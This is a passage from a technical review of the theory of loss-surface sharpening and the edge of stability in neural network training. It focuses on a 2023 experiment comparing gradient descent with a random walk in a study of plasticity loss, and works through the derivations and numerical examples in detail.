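The model fits the target when wq reaches 1, so w grows during training. But w also multiplies the irrelevant input, which contributes curvature λ₁w². Liu and colleagues prove that this quantity stays within 12% of the sharpness throughout training. Suppose λ₁ is 100 and training starts with w = 0.5, q = 1 and p close to zero. The sharpness is then about 25, and gradient flow ends with w² at about 0.69 and a sharpness of about 69. With a step size of 1/20, gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness is above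 40, so it has to reach a solution with a smaller w and a larger q. The proof restricts the starting weights and clips p to prevent erratic behavior, but it does not assume that sharpness rises.

The evidence that opposing signals drive sharpening in real networks is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the groups by eye and did not formally define an outlier. When they trained a small network to fit a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, where no point is unusual, they still found opposing groups, in neighboring stretches of the curve. They conclude that the signals depend on the network's internal features as well as on the data. That makes the idea more general but harder to refute, since it gives no way to predict which examples will conflict or how much sharpening they will cause.

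### Predicting the final sharpness from the data

Yoo and colleagues do predict an amount. Their linear network with one unit per layer extends the two-weight example to many inputs, and the dataset difficulty Q takes the place of y². With two layers, gradient flow conserves C = ‖u‖² − v², where u is the part of the first layer's weights that affects the outputs on the training data and v is the second layer's single weight. At a solution,

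v² = (√(C² + 4Q) − C)/2

A harder dataset thus forces v to be larger, which makes the output more sensitive to u.

For D layers with balanced weights, they prove upper and lower bounds on the sharpness at the solution. Both bounds contain the same main term:

Ŝ = (σ₁²/N) Q^((D−1)/D)

N is the number of examples and σ₁ is the strength of the data in its strongest direction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, Ŝ is 5,243 for a two-layer model, and the remaining term in the upper bound is 0.15. The bounds therefore give this model's sharpness almost exactly from the data alone.

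According to the formula, extra layers should raise the final sharpness when Q is above 1 and lower it when Q is below 1. For 1,000 images, the average Q is 44, and going from two layers to five raises Ŝ from 5,243 to 16,391. For 100 images, Q is 0.22, and the same change lowers Ŝ from 365 to 231.

Yoo and colleagues then trained larger networks on 50 random subsets of each dataset and compared their final sharpness with Ŝ. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network with 2,048 units per layer and 0.81 for a four-layer nonlinear network with 1,024. Depth also had opposite effects on small and larger subsets, as predicted. These results are the best quantitative support for any of the explanations. The absolute values did not match, though, so Ŝ ranks datasets better than it predicts their sharpness. Ŝ also contains σ₁, which varies between subsets along with Q, so the correlations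 do not show how much of the effect is due to difficulty. The tests also used squared loss on two-class subsets of at most a few hundred examples, which is very different from how large models are trained.

With the losses normally used for classification, sharpness can also rise for a reason that has little to do with weight growth. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) train a network with two hidden units on three points that no straight boundary can separate. They prove that, from suitable starting points, sharpness rises past the stability limit. It rises because an example contributes more to the curvature as its score moves from a confident value, right or wrong, toward zero. The same mechanism lowers sharpness late in training under cross-entropy, as scores move away from zero. Q does not capture this effect.

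### An identity that links curvature to the step size

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes another approach and asks what must hold for gradient descent on any smooth loss. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ the curvature along it, averaged over the step with more weight on its beginning. The loss then falls by exactly ½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) at that step. Adding up K steps gives

Σₖ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))

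Dividing by E, the sum of the squared step lengths, turns this into a statement about the average curvature along the path, in which longer steps count for more:

average of rₖ = 2/η − 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))/E

Because the loss can only fall by a limited amount, the last term shrinks toward zero if E keeps growing, and the average curvature must approach 2/η. For example, if the step size is 0.01, then 2/η is 200. If the loss falls by 1 in total, the average curvature is 180 when E has reached 0.1 and 198 when E has reached 1. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with four step sizes, Litman found that the average converged to 2/η within 4,000 steps.

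But when E is 0.01 in the same calculation, the average curvature is zero. Roughly the same happens in any run that follows gradient flow to a solution, because the squared steps then add up to about η times the fall in loss. The identity still holds, but it barely constrains the curvature. In the balanced two-weight example with very small steps, the average curvature along the path is 0.02, although the sharpness at the end is 2. On a quadratic surface with curvature below 2/η, the steps shrink geometrically, E levels off, and the sharpness never changes.

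The result supports the claim that if a run keeps taking sizable steps without the loss diverging, the curvature along those steps must average close to 2/η. This is narrower than Litman's claim that the result explains why training is forced toward 2/η from any starting point. The result applies to long runs at the edge of stability, but it does not explain why α is positive or why sharpness rises in runs that converge before they reach the edge.

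### Self-stabilization at the edge

At the edge, a positive α keeps pushing sharpness up, so something must push it back down. Damian and colleagues explain this with two quantities. Let x be the displacement of the parameters along the sharpest direction and e the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is negative when sharpness is below the limit. From one step to the next, approximately,

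xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηeₜ)xₜ

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η(α − cxₜ²/2)

where c is the squared length of ∇S. The first equation is the overshoot on a quadratic surface. If η is 0.01 and sharpness is 10 above the limit, each swing across the valley is 10% wider than the last. The second equation contains the new element. As x grows, the surface no longer looks quadratic, and its third derivatives add a term of (x²/2)∇S to the gradient. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term moves the parameters toward lower sharpness. Because x is squared, swings to either side push in the same direction.

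Sharpness therefore rises and falls in a cycle. While x is small, sharpness rises at the rate α and passes 2/η. The swings then widen, and once x² exceeds 2α/c, sharpness begins to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink until sharpness starts rising again. Averaged over many steps, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. It loses the part of each step that would have increased sharpness and keeps making progress in the other directions.

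The two-weight example shows the flattening force. With finite steps, C is no longer constant, and each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − y)². With a step size of 0.8, the sharpness limit is 2.5. A run that starts with C = 3 and an output of 1.01 is right beside a solution with sharpness 3.61. The output swings to 0.98, 1.04 and 0.93, and reaches 1.90 by the eighth step. These large errors shrink C rapidly. After eleven steps the output is 1.004, C is 0.17, and the nearby solution has sharpness 2.01. Gradient flow from the same start would have stayed close to its starting point. Unlike in a large network, the sharpness does not return to 2.5, because the network now fits the target and α is zero.

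The theory of Damian and colleagues explains how sharpness stays near 2/η if α is positive. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit at a time, and that the region with sharpness below 2/η is connected enough for training to make progress inside it. The second assumption can fail. In the two-weight example, a step size above 1 puts the limit below 2, and no solution is that flat. According to Liu and colleagues, Kreisler and colleagues proved in 2023 that the region can be disconnected in networks with one unit per layer. Liu and colleagues' own example, which has a second input, does have a suitable region, so the problem may be limited to very small models.

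### Gradient noise and flat minima

Progressive sharpening is compatible with the much older view, held by many researchers, that stochastic gradient descent prefers flat minima. The flattening term in the equation for e depends on x², regardless of what caused the displacement. At the edge, instability makes the parameters swing across the valley. In mini-batch training, gradient noise keeps them off the valley floor even when sharpness is well below 2/η. In both cases, the average gradient has a component that points toward flatter regions.

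Which effect is larger depends on the stage of training. While the loss is falling fast, the gradient is large, and so is α in most networks. Once the network has fitted its data, the gradient of the full loss is close to zero, and so is α. Only the effect of the noise remains, and it slowly moves the parameters toward flatter solutions. In the two-weight example, suppose the step size is 0.1 and noise in the target keeps the error fluctuating by about 0.1. Each step then reduces C by about 0.01%, so C takes about 6,900 steps to halve. By comparison, fitting the target takes fewer than 20 steps when C starts at 3 and the output starts near zero.

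Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, observed this separation of timescales while studying why brain cells' responses change after an animal has learned a task. They trained a small network to predict what a simulated agent would see next in a corridor, adding random noise to every parameter update. The loss leveled off quickly. The network then moved among equally good solutions toward flatter ones, over a period that could be orders of magnitude longer, while fewer and fewer of its hidden units stayed active. Nearly all of more than a thousand simulations, with different tasks, optimizers and kinds of noise, showed a fast phase followed by a slow one. With plain gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the loss converged.

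In this work, "flat" sometimes refers to a measure other than the largest eigenvalue. According to the theory that Ratzon and colleagues draw on, noise in the parameter updates lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues, while noise in the targets lowers the sum of the eigenvalues. A network can become flatter by either measure while its sharpness stays the same or rises.

Noise also has an effect during the fitting stage. Yoo and colleagues prove that in their two-layer model, mini-batch steps raise C more on average than full-batch steps do, under conditions that held in all their runs. A higher C means a smaller output weight v, and hence a flatter solution. The extra increase is proportional to η²(N − B)/B, where B is the batch size, so with 1,000 examples it is eleven times as large for batches of 10 as for batches of 100, other things being equal. This matches the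 experimental finding that small batches and large steps reduce sharpening. However, the theorem covers only single steps and does not prove that the whole run ends at a flatter solution.

Xu and colleagues show that noise can also raise sharpness. In their account, stochastic gradient descent with small steps favors solutions where the gradient varies little between batches. An example's gradient is its error multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the parameters. If the labels are much noisier for one output than for another, the network can reduce the variation by becoming less sensitive in the noisier output and more sensitive in the other, which may increase the total curvature. For a deep linear network with two outputs whose noise levels differ by a factor of ten, stochastic gradient descent reaches a solution about ten times as sharp as the flattest one available. The network ends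 at the flattest solution only when the noise is equal in all outputs.

Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, though in a special case they prove a similar result for the largest eigenvalue. In experiments with fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, more uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions. When they switched a linear network from mini-batches to full batches partway through training, sharpness stopped rising, which confirms that the noise was causing the rise. This sharpening is therefore distinct from the kind Cohen and colleagues found in full-batch training. The theory assumes small, stable steps, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists at the larger step sizes where training reaches the edge of stability.

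## The 2023 experiment comparing gradient descent with a random walk

Lyle and colleagues wanted to know why networks can lose plasticity even when training is stable and their units have not saturated. They measured the curvature of the loss surface for arbitrary new targets, whereas the early studies of progressive sharpening had measured it on the task that the network was learning. They compared a network trained by gradient descent with a copy whose parameters moved at random. The loss surface for new targets became sharper in both, but much faster in the trained network.

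### A task whose targets keep changing

The trained copy learned a small decision problem built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The problem has ten states and ten actions, both numbered 0 to 9. In state 3, for example, the network receives an image of a 3. Action 3 then earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns nothing. The next state is random and does not depend on the action.

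The training method was Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Its output Q(x, a) for an image x and an action a is an estimate of all future reward, with each further step into the future discounted by a factor γ below 1. Each training example is a transition, which consists of an image x, an action a, a reward r and the next image x′. The loss on a transition is

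ℓ(θ) = (Q_θ(x, a) − [r + γ max_b Q_θ′(x′, b)])²

The target, in square brackets, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state. That value comes from a target network, an older copy of the network with parameters θ′. Lyle and colleagues updated it every 5,000 steps. Between updates the targets stay fixed, and the network does ordinary regression. Each update changes the targets, so a long run is effectively a series of tasks on the same images.

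Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network fits its targets well before each update. The target network's outputs are near zero at first, so the targets are about 1 for correct actions and 0 for wrong ones. After the first update, the best action in any next state is worth about 1, and the targets rise to 1.9 and 0.9. After the second they are 2.71 and 1.71, and eventually they approach 10 and 9. Each new task raises all the targets by about the same amount, and the increases get smaller. This is a much milder change than giving every image a new random label.

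### Two copies with steps of equal length

Both copies start from the same random parameters. If θ stands for the parameters of the trained copy and φ for those of the random-walk copy, their updates are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η‖gₜ‖ zₜ/‖zₜ‖

Here gₜ is the gradient of the Q-learning loss on a batch of 512 transitions, the step size η is 0.001, and zₜ is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, one per parameter, redrawn at each step. If the gradient has length 2, both copies move 0.002. The data affect the random-walk copy only through the length of its steps. When an update of the target network raises the loss and lengthens the gradient, both copies take longer steps.

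Using plain stochastic gradient descent excludes another way of losing plasticity, which Lyle and colleagues demonstrated in a companion experiment. They trained a network with Adam to memorize random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, repeatedly replacing the labels with new ones. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most hidden units saturated.

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. By default, the average of the gradient moves 10% of the way to each new value, but the average of the squared gradient moves only 0.1% of the way. If a gradient jumps from 0.001 to 1 when the labels change, the next step is about three times as long as Adam's usual step for a steady gradient. Making the average of the squared gradient adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented the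 collapse. Plain gradient descent doesn't keep these averages, so the random-walk comparison doesn't have this problem.

### The probe loss

The Q-learning loss would have been a poor basis for comparing the copies, because only one of them trains on it. One part of its Hessian depends on how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters, and the other is proportional to the errors, as in the two-weight network. Training shrinks the errors in only one copy, so the two Hessians would differ for that reason alone.

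Lyle and colleagues therefore used a probe loss whose targets are equally far from each copy's own outputs. Each target is the network's current output plus a random number ε from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a network with a single output f, the probe loss is

ℓ(θ) = E[(f(θ, x) − f(θₜ, x) − ε)²]

where θₜ, the current parameters, stays fixed while θ varies. At the current parameters the error on each example is −ε, so the expected loss is 1 in both copies, and the Hessian is

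H = 2E[∇f ∇fᵀ] − 2E[ε∇²f]

If the noise is independent of the image, the second term averages to zero over many examples. The first term depends only on how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) attributes the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues in trained image classifiers to the first term, and most of the bulk to the second.

Curvature can rise much more under the probe loss than under the training loss. In the balanced run of the two-weight network, sharpness on the training loss doubled, while the sensitivity part, the only part that remains under the probe loss, grew a hundredfold.

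The sensitivity term doesn't contain the targets, so under a squared loss it is the same for any new targets on the same images. Random noise is therefore a reasonable stand-in for unknown future targets. The term could differ on new images, because the outputs may respond quite differently to the parameters.

### Estimating the Hessian's spectrum

Lyle and colleagues estimated the full distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues on a single large batch of transitions, using the method from Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao's *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019). The method uses the Lanczos algorithm, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, each time keeping only the part of the result perpendicular to the earlier vectors. After m rounds, it yields a small m × m matrix T, which describes how the Hessian acts within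 the m directions found.

The eigenvalues of T represent the Hessian's spectrum. Each is weighted by the squared first entry of its eigenvector in T, which estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues near it. Replacing each value with a narrow bell curve of the same weight and summing the curves gives a smooth density. Averaging over several random starting vectors makes the estimate more accurate.

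Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with 15,910 parameters, small enough that they could compute every eigenvalue exactly. With 90 rounds and ten starting vectors, the area between the estimated and exact densities was only about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. They computed Hessians on entire datasets, whereas the random-walk experiment used one batch, so the spectra from that experiment also contain some sampling error.

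They also had good reason to look beyond the largest eigenvalue, because two almost identical networks had nearly the same sharpness but trained at very different speeds. The networks differed only in how batch normalization computed its statistics. In a density plot, however, a single outlier eigenvalue from a network with a million parameters contributes only a millionth of the area, so it is invisible unless the vertical scale is logarithmic.

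### The matrix of gradient similarities

The other measurement compares the gradients of individual examples. Lyle and colleagues took 512 transitions, computed the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each one separately, and filled a 512 × 512 matrix with the cosines of the angles between them:

C[i, j] = ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖)

They call this the gradient covariance matrix, although dividing by the gradients' lengths removes all information about their size. An entry of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. A negative entry means a step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on the other, which is called gradient interference. If two gradients of length 1 have a cosine of −0.6, a small step that lowers the loss on one example by 0.01 raises the loss on the other by about 0.006.

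The matrix covers 130,816 distinct pairs, and any pattern would be hard to see if the rows and columns were in an arbitrary order. The researchers therefore sorted the transitions into ten clusters, to match the ten states of the decision problem, and rearranged the rows and columns so that members of a cluster are adjacent. Groups of transitions with similar gradients then appear as blocks.

The similarity matrix and the Hessian are closely related. Under a squared loss, the sensitivity part of the Hessian on 512 examples has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix of inner products between the examples' output gradients ∇f, multiplied by 2/512. Suppose all the output gradients have length s. If they are mutually perpendicular, the largest eigenvalue is 2s²/512. If they all lie along one line, it is 2s², 512 times as large. Sharpness can therefore rise because the output gradients get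 longer or because they become more aligned, and the similarity matrix helps distinguish these two causes. It also shows whether aligned gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions, which does not affect this part of the Hessian.

### What the experiment found

The spectral norm of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, rose in both copies. The outliers grew much faster under gradient descent, and only gradient descent produced negative gradient interference. Moving away from the initial parameters was thus enough to raise the curvature somewhat, but following the gradient raised it considerably more. High curvature together with opposing gradients resembles what Rosenfeld and Risteski found in image classifiers, where groups of images with opposing signals caused much of the sharpness.

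It is harder to say how much faster the outliers grew. Lyle and colleagues present the results as plots of the eigenvalue density and heat maps of gradient similarity, but neither the text nor the caption gives the sharpness of either copy at any point, or the ratio between the two. They do not state the architecture, the length of the run or the number of random seeds for this experiment, and they report no error bars. Their other experiments on the same kind of problem included a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, which would have about 670,000 parameters for MNIST images.

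The missing values also make it hard to connect the result to the edge of stability. With a step size η of 0.001, the sharpness limit for the training loss, 2/η, is 2,000. The trained copy may have come close to this limit, which would then have held its sharpness down, or it may have stayed far below it throughout.

The number of seeds matters most for the gradient similarities. Lyle and colleagues later computed the same kind of matrix for agents learning Atari games and found that its structure varied significantly between games, networks and even random seeds. If the plots come from a single pair of runs, a pattern that appears in only one of the two copies could therefore be partly luck.

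The meaning of a negative entry also depends on whether the examples shared the sign of their noise, which the paper does not specify. Under the probe loss, the gradient for one example is −2ε∇f, so its sign depends on the noise ε. If every example had its own independent noise, about half of the pairs would have negative cosines in each copy by chance. Negative interference appeared in only one copy, so probably either the examples shared the sign of their noise or the cosines in the random-walk copy were too small to notice. If the sign was shared, a negative entry means that raising the output for one image lowers it for another.

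### Interpretation and later citations

Lyle and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that gradient descent is biased toward a sharper loss surface for "not just the current task, but also new tasks".

In one setting, the experiment supports the claim that gradient descent leads to a sharper loss surface than a random walk does. It is weaker evidence about trainability, because the researchers did not train either copy of the network on the probe targets to see how quickly it could learn them. The paper's evidence on trainability comes from the learning curves of other networks.

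The paper was an oral presentation at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Later work tends to cite it for the general link between curvature and plasticity, without mentioning the random walk. *SingularClip* (2026), for example, credits it with connecting plasticity loss to changes in curvature over training. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cites it for the stronger finding that a larger top eigenvalue makes optimization harder and leads to plasticity loss. The random-walk experiment cannot support that causal claim, because it varied the direction of the steps and measured curvature as an outcome. Showing that curvature causes plasticity loss would require changing the curvature and measuring how well the network then learns.

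### The lack of replications

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the comparison or extended it to another architecture, optimizer or kind of task, though several later papers use some of the same elements. The claim that gradient descent sharpens the loss surface for new targets faster than random steps of equal length therefore rests on one small decision problem with MNIST images.

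*Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) compares the shape of a large image classifier's training path with that of a random walk, but it does not compare the curvature along the two paths. Each step of its random walk adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of η to every parameter, so in a network with p parameters each step is about η√p long, regardless of the gradient's length. Even if someone measured sharpness along that walk, its step lengths would not match those of training.

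*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also uses random perturbations, to test language models at different stages of pretraining. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. On a quadratic surface, adding independent noise of variance s² to every parameter raises the loss by an average of s²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The test is therefore related to progressive sharpening, but it depends on the total curvature rather than on the sharpest direction alone. The paper also reports that the loss becomes even more sensitive than the quadratic approximation predicts. Because the noise is added to trained models and no model takes a random walk from its initial parameters, the test cannot separate the effect of the gradient's direction from the effect of moving through parameter space.

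*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) measures sharpness under Adam and stochastic gradient descent, but without a random control. For Adam, it multiplies the sharpness by an effective step size, because Adam rescales every parameter's step, which makes the raw eigenvalue a poor guide to stability. Adding a random-walk copy to such an experiment would take little extra work, since the trained network supplies the step lengths and the code for measuring sharpness already exists.

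## What the random-walk comparison shows and what it leaves uncontrolled

Even without a replication, there is good reason to expect gradient descent to change curvature faster than a random walk with equal steps. A short gradient step changes sharpness in proportion to its length, whereas a random step of the same length usually changes it, on average, in proportion to its length squared, which is far less. But part of this advantage comes from moving in a consistent direction, and the experiment by Lyle and colleagues cannot separate that from any effect specific to the gradient.

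### First-order and second-order changes

After a step of length r along a unit vector u, the sharpness is approximately

S(θ + ru) ≈ S(θ) + r u·∇S + (r²/2) uᵀ(∇²S)u

where ∇²S is the matrix of second derivatives of the sharpness. Gradient descent has u = −∇L/‖∇L‖, which makes the first-order term

rα/‖∇L‖ = r‖∇S‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the downhill direction and the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. For a random u, this term is as often negative as positive and averages to zero. A random direction in d dimensions puts an average of 1/d of its squared length along each axis, so the second-order term averages

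(r²/2d) tr(∇²S)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Wen, Ma and Li apply the same averaging to the loss in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022). Near a minimum, the average rise in loss over random steps of a fixed length depends on the trace of the Hessian, while the largest rise depends on its largest eigenvalue. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) gives the average rise for a step of length ρ as ρ²/d times the trace, where d is the number of parameters, but the Taylor expansion gives half that.

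A single random step changes sharpness to first order, typically by r‖∇S‖/√d in either direction, but over many steps these changes largely cancel. Suppose a network has a million parameters and ∇S stays the same for 10,000 steps. The random changes then add up to about 0.1 r‖∇S‖. If cos φ is only 0.001, gradient descent changes sharpness by 10 r‖∇S‖, a hundred times as much. Even a weak alignment can therefore produce a large gap. The calculation does not explain why cos φ should be positive.

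The expansion also assumes that sharpness is differentiable. Damian and colleagues note that this is guaranteed when the largest eigenvalue is unique. Where two eigenvalues tie for largest, sharpness can have a kink. In the two-weight network this happens at a = b ≈ 0.71, where moving either way along the training path raises sharpness. At such a point, random steps raise average sharpness in proportion to r.

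### What the Hessian of the probe loss measures

Averaged over the noise, only the sensitivity part of the probe loss's Hessian remains. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per example, each divided by the square root of the number of examples. The averaged Hessian is then

H = 2JᵀJ

A small parameter change δ produces a mean squared output change of ‖Jδ‖². The largest eigenvalue, or probe sharpness, is twice the maximum of ‖Jδ‖²/‖δ‖², so it measures how sensitive the outputs are to parameter changes in the direction that affects them most.

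High sensitivity can help a network by letting it reach new targets with smaller parameter changes. It causes problems when the step size is too large for that level of sensitivity, or when a few directions are far more sensitive than the rest. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports one case where resetting parts of an Atari agent worked better than reducing its sharpness, even though the resets left much higher curvature.

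For the two-weight network with output ab, J is (b, a) and the probe sharpness is 2(a² + b²). *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) gives the sharpness of the training loss at an exact fit when the output is a product of any number of weights. It equals the squared product times the sum of 1/w² over the weights w, which is a² + b² for two weights. The probe sharpness is twice that because the probe loss has no factor of ½ in front of the squared error.

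The formula 2JᵀJ holds on average over the noise, so a finite batch leaves an error. With 512 independent draws, the mean of the noise is typically about 0.044 away from zero, which shifts the measured curvature in the two-weight network by about 0.09. At a = b = 0.1, this error is larger than the true probe sharpness of 0.04. At a = b = 1, the probe sharpness is 4, so the error hardly matters.

### Step counts in the two-weight network

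Suppose the target is 1 and training starts at a = b = 0.1. The probe-loss counterpart of α is 8ab(1 − ab), which is positive whenever the output lies between zero and the target. Probe sharpness therefore rises from the start, even while sharpness on the training loss is falling. At a = b = 0.5, a gradient step of length 0.01 raises probe sharpness by about 0.028, while a random step of the same length raises it by 0.0002 on average.

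The path from a = b = 0.1 to a = b = 1 is 1.27 long, so descent with steps of 0.01 takes about 127 steps to raise probe sharpness from 0.04 to 4. On average, a random step of the same length adds its squared length, 0.0001, to a² + b². The random walk therefore takes about 19,800 steps on average to raise that sum from 0.02 to 2. With steps half as long, descent needs about 255 steps and the random walk about 79,200.

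The random walk in the experiment used the same varying step lengths as gradient descent. For small step sizes η, the squared lengths of these steps add up to roughly η times the total fall in the loss. The loss in the two-weight network falls by 0.49, so with η = 0.01 the squared lengths add up to about 0.0049. By the time descent has raised probe sharpness to nearly 4, the matched random walk has raised it from 0.04 to an average of 0.05. With η = 0.001, the random walk reaches only 0.041, while descent still ends near 4. The gap on a fixed task therefore depends heavily on the step size, so a single ratio between the two copies would be weak evidence about gradient descent in general.

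The gap widens further with depth. With three weights instead of two, and the same start and target, gradient descent raises probe sharpness ten-thousandfold, from 0.0006 to 6, because each weight's effect on the output is multiplied by the other two.

### Why random steps still raise sharpness

Random steps make weights larger. A random step s is on average perpendicular to the current parameters, so

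E‖θ + s‖² = ‖θ‖² + r²

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) uses this reasoning to analyze the weights of individual units during training. The squared norm of a random walk keeps growing without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and eventually balances the growth. Larger weights in one layer amplify the effect of changes in other layers, which raises the probe sharpness.

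The growth may be very slow. If the initial weights are Gaussian, they stay independent and Gaussian after independent Gaussian noise is added, with a slightly larger variance. The random-walk copy is therefore almost equivalent to a fresh network with larger initial weights. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the squared norm of the weights starts at about 1,034 if each weight's initial variance is 1 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. Ten thousand random steps of length 0.01 add 1 to that squared norm, which should raise the probe sharpness by roughly 0.2%. Doubling the sharpness would take four to five million such steps.

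With the experiment's step size of 0.001, a step of length 0.01 requires a gradient of length 10. If Lyle and colleagues used a network like this one, the rise they saw in the random-walk copy required a very long run or very large gradients, or came partly from sampling noise. The random walk is also a narrow test of what happens when a network leaves its initial distribution, because it changes little about that distribution except its scale.

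Convexity is another reason for the rise. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix H is the maximum of vᵀHv over all unit vectors v. For each v, vᵀHv is linear in H, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Random changes to H that average to zero therefore cannot lower its largest eigenvalue on average. For example, if both eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1, adding 0.1 to either one and subtracting 0.1 from the other raises the largest eigenvalue to 1.1.

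Random changes to the parameters can change the average Hessian, so convexity alone does not guarantee that sharpness rises. In a deep linear network, however, each entry of J is a sum of products in which no weight appears twice, so a random step leaves the average of J unchanged. Because the square of J's largest singular value is a convex function of J, average probe sharpness cannot fall. The same argument applies to a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, if the steps are too small to switch any unit on or off.

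Normalization can reverse the effect of weight growth. Kosson and colleagues explain that it can make a unit's output independent of the length of its weight vector, in which case the gradient is inversely proportional to that length. Random growth therefore makes such a network less sensitive to its parameters. Random perturbations can also lower curvature when gradient steps pull the parameters back. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) proves that, near a minimum, perturbed gradient steps reduce the trace of the Hessian on average as long as the trace still has a large enough slope. The random-walk copy has no gradient steps to pull it back, so it is a poor model of the noise in stochastic gradient descent.

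### Equal step length is not equal distance

After n steps of length r, a random walk in many dimensions is about r√n from its start. Ten thousand steps of length 0.01 therefore take it about 1 unit away, while the same steps in a straight line would take it 100 units away. If the trained copy moved much farther than the random-walk copy, distance could account for part of the difference in curvature.

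The two-weight network shows how much this can matter:

| Movement over 127 steps of 0.01 | Distance from start | Probe sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.27 | 4.0 |
| One random direction, kept throughout | 1.27 | 3.3 on average |
| A new random direction at each step | about 0.11 | 0.07 on average |

Most of the gap between descent and the random walk disappears when the random steps all go in the same direction. But this network has only two weights, a and b, so any direction changes a weight that affects the output. If the network also had 998 weights that did not affect the output, a fixed random direction would put only 0.2% of its squared length into a and b, and the average probe sharpness after 127 steps would be 0.046. The choice of direction would then explain nearly the whole gap. A real network falls between these two cases, because most of its weights have some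 effect on the output.

Real training paths are neither straight nor fully random. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) found that the paths of a linear model and a large image classifier resembled a random walk with drift. According to *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, if a random walk has constant step length, its displacements from the start to the halfway point and from the start to the end have a cosine of about 0.71, compared with 1 for a straight path. The paths of a 50-layer image classifier held a more consistent direction than random walks did. Yet soon after training began, the classifier's net movements in successive epochs (full passes through the training data) pointed partly against each other, so some of the movement canceled out.

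Gradient descent can end up closer to its start than the matched random walk. When a network swings back and forth across a valley, its long steps largely cancel, while the random walk takes equally long steps with nothing to reverse them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyzed a random walk that starts at the minimum of a quadratic loss and is pulled back toward it. Its distance from the minimum at first grows as √n, where n is the number of steps, and then stays almost constant. If the pull removes 1% of the displacement at each step, the distance levels off at about seven step lengths, which a free random walk reaches in about 50 steps.

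*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) models training as a random walk on a randomly shaped loss surface. In this model, distance from the start grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps, n, which is eventually much slower than √n. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, found that the distance gradient descent moves can stay about the same or shrink as networks get wider.

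Lyle and colleagues do not report how far either copy moved. If the trained copy moved farther, their result overstates the effect of the gradient's direction. If it moved a shorter distance, the result is stronger evidence for that effect than it appears.

### How a step affects the layers

When Gaussian noise has the same variance for every parameter, each layer's average share of a step's squared length is proportional to its number of parameters. In the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the first layer gets 60% on average, the second 39% and the output layer 0.8%. Gradient descent need not follow these proportions. If it puts 20% of its squared length into the output layer, it moves that layer about five times as far as a random step of the same total length does. This difference could affect the comparison, since Li and colleagues found that the norm of the output layer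 usually rises and falls with sharpness. Random noise also moves the weights attached to pixels that are zero in every image. These weights have no effect on the output and receive no gradient.

Even within a layer, steps of equal length can have very different effects. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) show in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that the gradient of a weight matrix on a single example has rank one and lines up with the layer's input. They recommend measuring weight changes by the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector, rather than ordinary length. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-one gradient step changes the layer's response to that example about 23 times as much as Gaussian noise of the same length, and its spectral norm is about 11 times as large.

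These figures are for a batch of one, whereas Lyle and colleagues used batches of 512, whose gradients can be spread over many more directions. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) studies models with a fixed layer of random features. In these models, the gradient's nuclear rank, roughly the number of directions it is spread over, starts small but grows within a few steps to a size that depends on the number of features. The difference between gradient and random steps may therefore be largest at the very start of training.

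### Changing targets

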